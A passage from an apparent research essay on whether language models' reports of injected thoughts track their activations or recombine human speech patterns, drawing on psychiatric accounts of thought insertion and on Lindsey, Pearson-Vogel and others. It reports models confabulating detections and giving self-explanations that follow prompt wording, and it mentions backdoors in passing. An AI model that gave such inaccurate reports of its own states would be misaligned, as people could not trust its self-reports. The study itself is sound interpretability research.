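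The account is harder to apply to thoughts, which produce no sensations for the brain to compare with a prediction. *Agency and Anxiety* says it is unclear how a comparator could be involved in thinking at all. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* defends a version of the account for inner speech. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* reports that researchers now see Frith's theory as "outdated, but seminal". As its title indicates, *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* challenges the role of prediction even in bodily action.

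Language models fit the comparator account better than human thinkers do in one respect. A model computes a prediction for each token and then receives the token the software picked, so it has two things to compare. Lindsey suggests that a model disowns "bread" by using attention to compare the word with an earlier prediction, and that mechanism would be a comparator. If models have one, they and people may both say "I didn't mean that" because a result failed to match a prediction, even though models got the words from people.

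This doesn't apply neatly to noticing an injected thought, because an injection adds no token for the model to check. Lindsey speculates that a model might instead detect activations that are unexpected given the context. The models never encountered injections in training, so such a mechanism would have had to develop for some other purpose.

### Alien contents or alien thinking?

When a patient says that Eamonn Andrews's thoughts come into their mind, they could mean that Andrews is doing his thinking there, or only that the results of his thinking appear there. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson argue for the second reading. In their view, people with inserted thoughts experience the content of a thought almost as if they were perceiving it, and they are not mistaken about who is thinking.

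Ratcliffe and Wilkinson's evidence is that people describe the same experience sometimes as a thought and sometimes as a voice. Many voices don't sound like anything. In one study they cite, 71% of people who heard voices heard them only inside their heads. In Ratcliffe and Wilkinson's own questionnaire, one respondent placed the voice "at some kind of border between thinking and hearing", and several compared it to telepathy. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson admit that such reports are vague and that their case is not conclusive.

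They also suggest how this might happen, though only for some cases. A thought can take shape gradually, as when a vague unease at the airport turns into the realization that one has forgotten one's passport. If the thought taking shape is "you are worthless", a person who dreads it and tries to avoid it will confront it as something separate, much as they would confront an abusive letter. On this account, people treat thoughts as their own by default and disown one only if something extra happens.

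The distinction is easier to apply to a model, because the experimenter knows what changed. Concept injection adds content to the activations without changing the weights, so the same network does all the processing. The model would therefore be accurate if it reported "something put this content here", but not if it reported "somebody else is thinking in me". Gemma 3 27B also sometimes confused thinking with perceiving, when it reported an injected concept as an object in a blank picture.

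### Opus 4.1's phrases beside the patients'

The table compares phrases from people's reports, quoted by López-Silva and by Ratcliffe and Wilkinson, with phrases from Lindsey's transcripts. The injected concept is in brackets.

| Feature | People | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival from elsewhere | "the houses had put them in my head" | "arriving from outside my usual generative process" (poetry) |
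| Difference from ordinary thinking | "just like my mind working, but it isn't" | "distinct from the natural flow of our conversation" (constellations) |
| Likeness to hearing | "Almost like how telepathy would sound" | "like a gentle intrusion or a whisper" (poetry) |
| Intensity | "from bearable to intrusive" | "artificially prominent in my processing" (dust) |
| Another agent | "They are his thoughts" | "as if someone just 'turned on' this concept" (constellations) |

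The first four pairs are close enough to support the sceptic. "Generative process" is a phrase from writing about AI, but it is used where a person would say "my mind". Opus 4.1's reasons are also familiar from human cases. It called the constellations artificial because nothing in the conversation gave it a reason to think about stars, and Humpston and Broome describe an inserted thought as one with no remembered connection to earlier thoughts. With "secrecy" injected, Opus 4.1 could not tell whether the thought was "genuinely injected or just my own reflection".

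The last pair is less similar. The patient says whose thoughts they are, but none of the answers in Lindsey's main set of examples treats the concept as somebody else's thought. Two of them compare the injection to someone switching something on, which implies that the thing was already there. This is a fair description of concept injection, but the match may be luck, since people often say that a part of a neural network "activates".

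The mood also differs. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson report that voices most often deliver insults and abuse, and that anxiety tends to rise just before they start. Opus 4.1 wrote of a gentle intrusion and an invitation, and twice ended by asking the researcher whether its answer was right, so it sounds like a helpful assistant using a patient's figures of speech.

Lindsey does not rely on any of this wording. A pattern made from text in capital letters led Opus 4.1 to call the thought "overly intense", but Lindsey warned that the prompt had probably encouraged this description. In Lindsey's view, the experiment can verify only that the model detected an injection and identified the concept.

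### Human templates for the other states

The other machine-specific states can also be compared to human experiences, but most of these comparisons fit less well. Nobody has measured how well they fit, so the ratings in the table are judgements about how much of a person's description would still be true of a model.

| Machine-specific state | Nearest human template | Where the comparison fails | Fit |
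|---|---|---|---|
| Altered activations | Thought insertion or influenced thinking | The pattern is not anybody else's thought | Close |
| A prefilled sentence | A forged statement | The victim of a forgery can remember not writing it | Close |
| A single prefilled word | A slip of the tongue | The speaker of a slip did produce the word | Partial |
| A disposition from fine-tuning | Conditioning or hypnosis | A person may remember the sessions | Fairly close |
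| A backdoor | A hypnotist's cue word | Training can install it without any suggestion in words | Partial |
| A filling context window | Running out of time | Time passes even if nobody writes anything | Partial |
| Text cut into tokens | Reading by syllables | A reader can still see the letters | Loose |
| Sampling temperature | Mood or drunkenness | The setting acts only after the network has finished its computation | Loose |
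| Routing to experts | None | | None |

A model that takes a prefill for a slip of the tongue would apologize, while one that takes it for a forgery would accuse someone of tampering. When the open models in Cetoli's test mentioned a swapped word, they tended to treat it as somebody's slip, which is the more familiar template but was the wrong one.

Stories of conditioning and hypnosis give a fine-tuned model a way to say it has a tendency it did not choose, but they don't indicate which tendency it has.

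A filling context window is more like running out of paper in an exam than running out of time, because paper and the window both fill only as somebody writes. But people write far more about deadlines, and Cognition's "context anxiety" and Anthropic's cooking-show clock also draw on that language. A model that rushes because it has adopted the language of deadlines may misjudge how much room it has.

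Syllables are a poor analogy for tokens, because nobody would pronounce "strawberry" as str + aw + berry. A closer analogy is someone who knows a word only by ear and has to recall its spelling. Mood and drunkenness are even weaker analogies for sampling temperature. Routing has no human counterpart, yet Geiping's models learned to name their experts. The closeness of a human analogy therefore better predicts how easily a model can talk about a state than whether it can report the state correctly.

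### What a template can and cannot supply

Human reports of alien thoughts closely resemble models' reports of concept injection, so human text can supply nearly everything that makes the models' reports striking. It provides the wording, which Opus 4.1 used even when it denied an injection. It also provides the category "not mine", because writers have described in detail how a thought can occur in one person's mind and belong to another. A model does not have to invent that idea to apply it to "dust".

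The emotional tone of a model's report can also come from human reports. People describe unwanted thoughts as sudden, vivid or disturbing whatever the thoughts are about, and a model can attach those adjectives to any concept. In some of Lindsey's transcripts, Opus 4.1 also claimed to be having an emotional reaction to the injection, which the experiment had no way to check. People have blamed neighbours, machines, presenters and houses for their alien thoughts, so almost any outside agent a model named would fit the human pattern.

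But a model can't learn from human reports on which trial the researcher has injected something. It could borrow the wording of the patient who blamed Chris, but it would still need to know whether that wording applies to the current trial. The prompt doesn't provide that information, because it is the same on every trial. A model that only copied the wording would be equally likely to report an injected thought with or without an injection, which is a likelihood ratio of 1, but Opus 4.1's ratio is not 1.

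The template also leaves a gap for the concept, which models sometimes fill with an unrelated word. A version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals sometimes claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none, most often naming "apple" or "elephant". When Lindsey injected random patterns, or concept patterns with the sign reversed, the words that models claimed to notice included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", which had no visible connection to the injection. Lederman and Mahowald found that the wrong answers of large open models also tended to be common words for concrete things.

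A model with only a template and a stock of common words would rarely name "betrayal" or "justice", the kind of concept Opus 4.1 identified best. But the injection can push the model towards the right word, so the model's "yes" is still better evidence than the word it names. When Qwen3-235B reports an injected thought about an apple after researchers injected something else, human text can explain the sentence, and the frequency of the word can explain "apple". Neither explains why the model said "yes" on that trial and "no" when researchers had injected nothing.

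## Can old patterns of speech with new content explain these reports?

Recombination means producing a new statement by filling a familiar template with content that the template never had in the training text. For example, patients have blamed presenters, houses and machines for their thoughts, but presumably none has blamed an activation vector. A model that blames one can't have copied the whole sentence from a patient, though it may have assembled it from familiar parts.

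### A sentence that nobody wrote

Suppose a model writes, "I feel an activation vector pressing in from outside." It could have arrived at this sentence as follows.

1. It has read many accounts that fit the frame "I feel X pressing in from outside", where X is a voice, a presence or a thought.
2. It has read textbooks in which researchers add activation vectors to a network.
3. A researcher's prompt mentions neural networks and injected patterns, then asks what the model notices.
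4. The question makes the frame likely, and the technical prompt makes "an activation vector" a likely choice for X.

The model doesn't need information about its own activations for these steps, so it could write the same sentence whether or not the researcher had added a vector. New sentences are also easy to produce, because 1,000 frames and 1,000 technical terms give a million combinations, most of which nobody has written.

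Sometimes a sentence keeps details from its template that don't fit a model, and these reveal where it came from. "Pressing" suits a body, but a list of numbers doesn't press on anything. Gemini's claim to have read its elephant poem aloud similarly repeats what poets say. But a recombined sentence can contain no such details, so a report that fits the machine perfectly may still have been produced by recombination.

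### The abstract form of the mimicry argument

In their 2024 preprint, Schwitzgebel and Pober anticipate the objection that models write new sentences. They reply that a new sentence can still mimic a pattern in human text if we describe the pattern "more abstractly". The monarch's wing pattern would correspond to a way of talking about oneself, so the model's sentence doesn't have to match any particular human sentence.

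They concede that post-trained assistants are no longer pure mimics, and they add in the published paper that the mimicry argument would stop applying to models trained mainly through direct engagement with the world. Until models are trained that way, anyone inferring a state from a mimic's output needs either independent evidence of the state or an argument that the output requires it.

Whether the abstract version can be refuted depends on how abstract the pattern is. A frame with an empty slot is a definite pattern, and a model can't use it to detect when its activations have changed. But the pattern could also be "people report something unusual when something unusual has happened to them". A model that matched this pattern in its own case would report an injection when there was one. Its reports would then track the state even if we called them mimicry, a description that would also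 fit human speech.

In an example from Schwitzgebel and Pober, a child hears an adult say "blicket" in front of a blicket and repeats the word. The child copied the word, but Schwitzgebel and Pober attribute the utterance to the child's own understanding that it refers to the object. As with Alex the parrot, the test is why the speaker uses the borrowed words on a particular occasion.

Their claim that a model's responses depend on the human texts and not on the world can also be tested on self-reports, if we replace "the world" with "the model's activations". The claim then implies that, with the training text and prompt held fixed, an injection should not change how often the model reports one. If it does, the abstract version is wrong about those reports. A defender could reply that the model had matched a still more abstract pattern, but would then need to name a result that the pattern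 rules out.

Stricter audiences also make mimicry harder. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest that a mimic could fool a god-like receiver only by acquiring the feature it was imitating. An experimenter who knows which trials contained an injection is harder to satisfy than a reader who sees one transcript, because the model's reports must depend on the injection or be right by luck. However, developers have rarely trained models to satisfy such an experimenter, so we can't assume that learning to imitate people has given models this ability.

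### Chatbots as role-players

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) offer a related explanation, that a chatbot plays a character that fits the conversation so far, drawing on the novels, interviews and articles in its training text. They compare it to an improvising performer because it doesn't choose the character in advance. They also hold that it is "role-play all the way down", meaning that the base model has no true voice underneath the characters.

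This account explains how a model can talk about itself in technical terms. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a character's idea of itself can come from the prompt and from technical literature in the training text. A model trained on text about language models can therefore play an AI that knows it is an AI, or one whose thoughts a researcher has altered. *Agentic Large Language Models* draws the sceptical conclusion that role-play disconnects self-reports from the model, since the same model can play characters that claim consciousness and others that deny it.

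Shanahan and colleagues suggest a test similar to the later ones with secret words and numbers. In a game of twenty questions, the user asks the model to reveal its object, then regenerates the answer to see whether the object changes. The researchers expect made-up answers to vary, while a false answer stored in the model's weights should stay much the same.

The test is less helpful for injected thoughts, because a model can give a consistent name by drawing on its stock of easy examples. Qwen3-235B guessed "apple" so often that its confabulations would usually look stable. Lederman and Mahowald found that this answer depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. The model nearly always gives "apple" when asked to name a word, but gave it a probability of only 2.4% when asked to pick a random one.

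Role-play is also compatible with tracking. An actor who plays a patient can have a real headache and mention it in character, and a model could use the voice of a fictional AI to report a real change in its activations. The role would explain the voice, but an experimenter would still have to test whether the report depended on the change. Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models and leave open how far it applies after fine-tuning. This limit matters because Macar and colleagues found that models could distinguish injected trials from controls only after post-training.

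### Form, timing and content

We can separate three aspects of a report about an injected thought: its wording, the trials on which the model makes it, and the concept it names. Recombination explains the wording very well. But if recombination were the only cause, the model would make these reports as fluently and as often without an injection as with one, and the concepts it named would depend on the prompt and the model's habits rather than on what was injected.

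For some models, the prediction about rates is correct. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Ferrara scored the answers by the chance that an answer from an altered trial looks more like a detection than one from an unaltered trial. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007. In two of the models, probes identified altered trials with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so the information was present in those models. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer but expressed less confidence in it when its activations were altered.

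Other models get the timing right more often than the content. In Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' experiments with pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B usually noticed an injected concept but rarely named it. It reported only 9% of random patterns and nothing when there was no injection. When it only had to produce a word under the same injection, it gave the concept in 8.7% of trials, which was more often than it named the concept in its reports. Recombination can account for the wrong names, but some other mechanism is also needed to account for the detections.

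### A document about introspection

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of giving a model a better template. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and changed only how it processed the first part of a conversation.

In the main version, the researchers first told the model that they might inject thoughts, as in Lindsey's experiment. While the model processed this message and a fixed reply, they added a concept vector to the middle third of the model's layers. They then stopped the injection but kept the keys and values the model had already computed. In the next message, they asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. They supplied the words "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word.

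The text was identical with and without the injection, and nothing disturbed the model's processing of the question. Any difference therefore had to come through the stored keys and values.

In some conversations, the first message also included a document that explained how attention gives a model access to its earlier activations, argued that language models can introspect, and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The table shows the average probability of "yes" over nine concepts, each with ten versions of its vector.

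| First message | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With the document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document raised false positives by 0.6 percentage points and correct detections by 39.6 points. With the document, "yes" was about 50 times as likely after an injection as without one, compared with only 1.5 times as likely without the document, though the 1.5 figure is very sensitive to rounding. If the document had only taught the model to talk about injected thoughts, false positives and correct detections should have risen together.

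The document also made the first message longer, so the injection covered more tokens. To control for this, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried three other texts of similar length: meaningless filler, a cheerful text about gardening and a history of human introspection. Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing, was 70% with the document about AI and at most 57% with the other texts. So in this version of the experiment, a text about introspection in general was not enough to produce the higher accuracy, even though it described people inventing reasons for choices they had not made.

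Other wordings complicate the result. When the researchers asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" without mentioning any mechanism, accuracy was already 68% with no document and was highest, at 84%, with the meaningless filler. This question is also easier, since a concept could be salient to the model without the model noticing any interference.

The model also accepted a false explanation. In one version, the prompt attributed the change to fine-tuned weights, although the researchers had altered only the activations. With the document about introspection, accuracy was again 84%, higher than with the correct explanation. A "yes" in that version usually came when the researchers had made a change, but it affirmed the wrong cause. The researchers conclude that the model apparently cannot tell what kind of intervention they made.

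### How much of the concept gets through?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify which concept they had injected. They gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts in random order, with "no injection" as a further option. The answer was a digit, so a simple tendency to write words related to bread would not favour the right digit.

They measured the result in bits. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes

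log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits

If C is the injected concept and G the model's guess, the guess supplies

I(C; G) = H(G) − H(G | C)

where H is the entropy from the previous experiments, now with logarithms to base 2. H(G) measures how much the guesses vary overall, and H(G | C) how much they still vary once we know which concept the researchers injected. The difference is zero if the guesses have nothing to do with the concept.

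With the document about AI introspection, the guesses supplied 1.05 of the 3.17 bits, or about 33%. The remaining 2.12 bits are equivalent to a choice among four to five equally likely concepts (2^2.12 ≈ 4.3). Without the document, the guesses supplied 0.61 bits, about 19%, even though the model almost always denied an injection when asked. The best of the 24 combinations of wording and document supplied 1.66 bits, about 52%.

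The 1.05 bits were very unevenly distributed. This table shows the probability the model gave to some of the concepts when each was injected, and the average across all nine injections.

| Concept | When injected | Average over all injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

This model seems to favor "programming" as Qwen3-235B favored "apple", perhaps because developers trained it specifically on code. It gave "programming" almost all of the probability when that was the right answer, but also a large share when it wasn't. "Love" is better evidence of tracking, because the model was eight times as likely to choose it when that concept had been injected as it was on average. The model was less likely than usual to choose "death" when the concept was death. Averaged over all nine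 concepts, the probability of the right answer was about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

The number of bits is also different from the number of correct answers. If a model always answered "cats" when the injected concept was bread and "bread" when it was cats, those guesses would be wrong but perfectly informative, because a person with a table of the model's errors could work out the injected concept from them.

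The researchers calculated the 1.05 bits from an estimate of what the model would have answered at layer 62 of its 64, with the "no injection" option removed, rather than from the answers it gave. The information fell sharply in the last two layers. A third of the information needed to identify the concept was therefore available near the end of the network, but a user who read the model's answers would have received less.

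Lederman and Mahowald object that such measurements show only that the injected pattern persists, not that the model recognizes it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, but their result still counts against recombination as a full explanation of the guesses, because neither a familiar template nor an identical transcript contains information about which concept the researchers chose.

### Unlocking a report or lowering a threshold?

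The document may have made a real report possible by giving the model a description it could apply to a signal it already had. Or it may only have made the model more likely to answer "yes", so that a weaker signal was enough.

The simplest version of the threshold explanation is that the document pushed the model towards "yes" by the same amount with or without an injection. Without an injection, the document raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.8%, which multiplied the odds by about 4. The same push would have raised the probability on injected trials from 0.3% to about 1.2%, but it rose to 39.9%. Averaging over concepts can't explain the gap, since multiplying the odds by 4 can at most quadruple the probability for each concept.

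A more complicated threshold could explain the reports. When the researchers estimated the model's answer from layers 58 to 62, the probability of "yes" approached 100% with an injection, but the last few layers reduced it. Those last layers may act as a gate that normally blocks the signal, and the document may help open the gate. This would resemble the default "no" that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma, though nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same. If the gate lets through a signal that depends on the injection, the document enables the report by lowering the threshold.

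The model is less likely to have learned from the document how to examine itself. It did better with a false account of the intervention than with a true one, and needed no account when the question was vague. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that mentioning manipulated internals may trigger a denial the model was trained to give, which the document then overcomes, but they haven't tested this.

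The document might also have left the model less certain of its "no", and therefore easier for an injection to sway. Injections did affect the model's answers to some other questions it found difficult, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With the correct description of the injection, these answers shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, while answers to obvious questions shifted by less than 0.2. But the answer to the question about injected thoughts shifted more, by 39.1 points, and a false positive rate of 0.8% doesn't suggest that the document made the model very uncertain.

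The same document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Without it, the model's balanced accuracy was 75.2%. With it, the false positive rate rose to 97% and balanced accuracy fell to 37.9%. These figures imply that the model said "yes" on about 73% of injected trials, so it was more likely to report an injection when there hadn't been one. This looks very much like recombination, since a text claiming that models can detect injected thoughts led the model to report them almost regardless of whether they were there.

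Qwen2.5-72B improved from 55% to 88.6% with the document, but most of the other texts helped it about as much. A template can therefore elicit a report in one model, override it in another, and make little difference in a third, so researchers can't assume that a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

### Controls for recombination

One useful control would be to ask models about a made-up machine state. An experimenter could invent "lateral key drift", write a technical document about it as persuasive as the one about introspection, and ask models whether they detect it. Nobody could have trained a model on this state, because it doesn't exist. The experimenter would run the test with and without an ordinary concept injection.

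A model that only recombines old patterns of speech would report drift as readily as injected thoughts, and at the same rate whether or not it had received an injection. A model that notices disturbances but accepts any description of them would report drift mainly on the injected trials. A model that recognizes an injection as an injection would deny drift. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would probably be the second kind, since it readily attributed an injection to fine-tuning. Lederman and Mahowald's question about feeling hands was a similar control, but developers often train models to deny having bodies. A question about an invented technical state would avoid that trained denial.

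The experimenter could also use new words for real states, as in the blicket example. The prompt would define "dax" as a pattern added during the first paragraph and "wug" as a pattern added during the second, and would swap the definitions on half of the trials. Human text contains no accounts of having a dax, so the model would need information about where the injection occurred to use the right word. Using the right word would still not show that the model represented the injection as a state of its own.

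Sham interventions are a second control. These are usually trials with no injection, but the experimenter could also falsely announce that an injection had just taken place. One reason to do this is that *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models' self-reports followed the soothing wording used to describe a tool, although the state of their task had not changed. In Gemini and Grok, the effect persisted even when the prompt told them to ignore such wording. The paper acknowledges that the wording may have changed the models' internal states, as a placebo can change how a patient feels. A false announcement would have the same ambiguity, but it would at least show how much of a report an experimenter can produce with words alone.

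Some shams should also disturb the model without adding a concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random ones of the same size. Over 16 combinations of wording and document, this raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. Ferrara argues that matching the size makes this control too easy to pass, because a random vector usually disrupts a model's output less than a meaningful one of equal size. A fairer comparison would strengthen the random vector until both vectors changed the model's other predictions equally. Ferrara properly matched these effects for only one model.

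A third control is to give a second model the same text. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Llama named an injected pain state in 4 of 120 trials under the most favourable conditions. A report based on the text alone named it in 3 of the same 120, so almost none of Llama's apparent success required the injection. When the reports are about a model's dispositions, the second model can also receive records of that model's past behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar gave such records to Claude Sonnet 4 as an outside analyst, and its predictions correlated at 0.28 with the behaviour of the models it was assessing. When those models were given their own records, their predictions correlated at only 0.19.

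To test whether the answer could be worked out from the text, the second model should be as capable as possible. An undisturbed copy of the same model is a better choice for testing whether a report only puts new content into old patterns of speech, because both copies have learned the same templates and habits of speech. If the disturbed copy reports an injection more often, those templates and habits cannot explain the difference.
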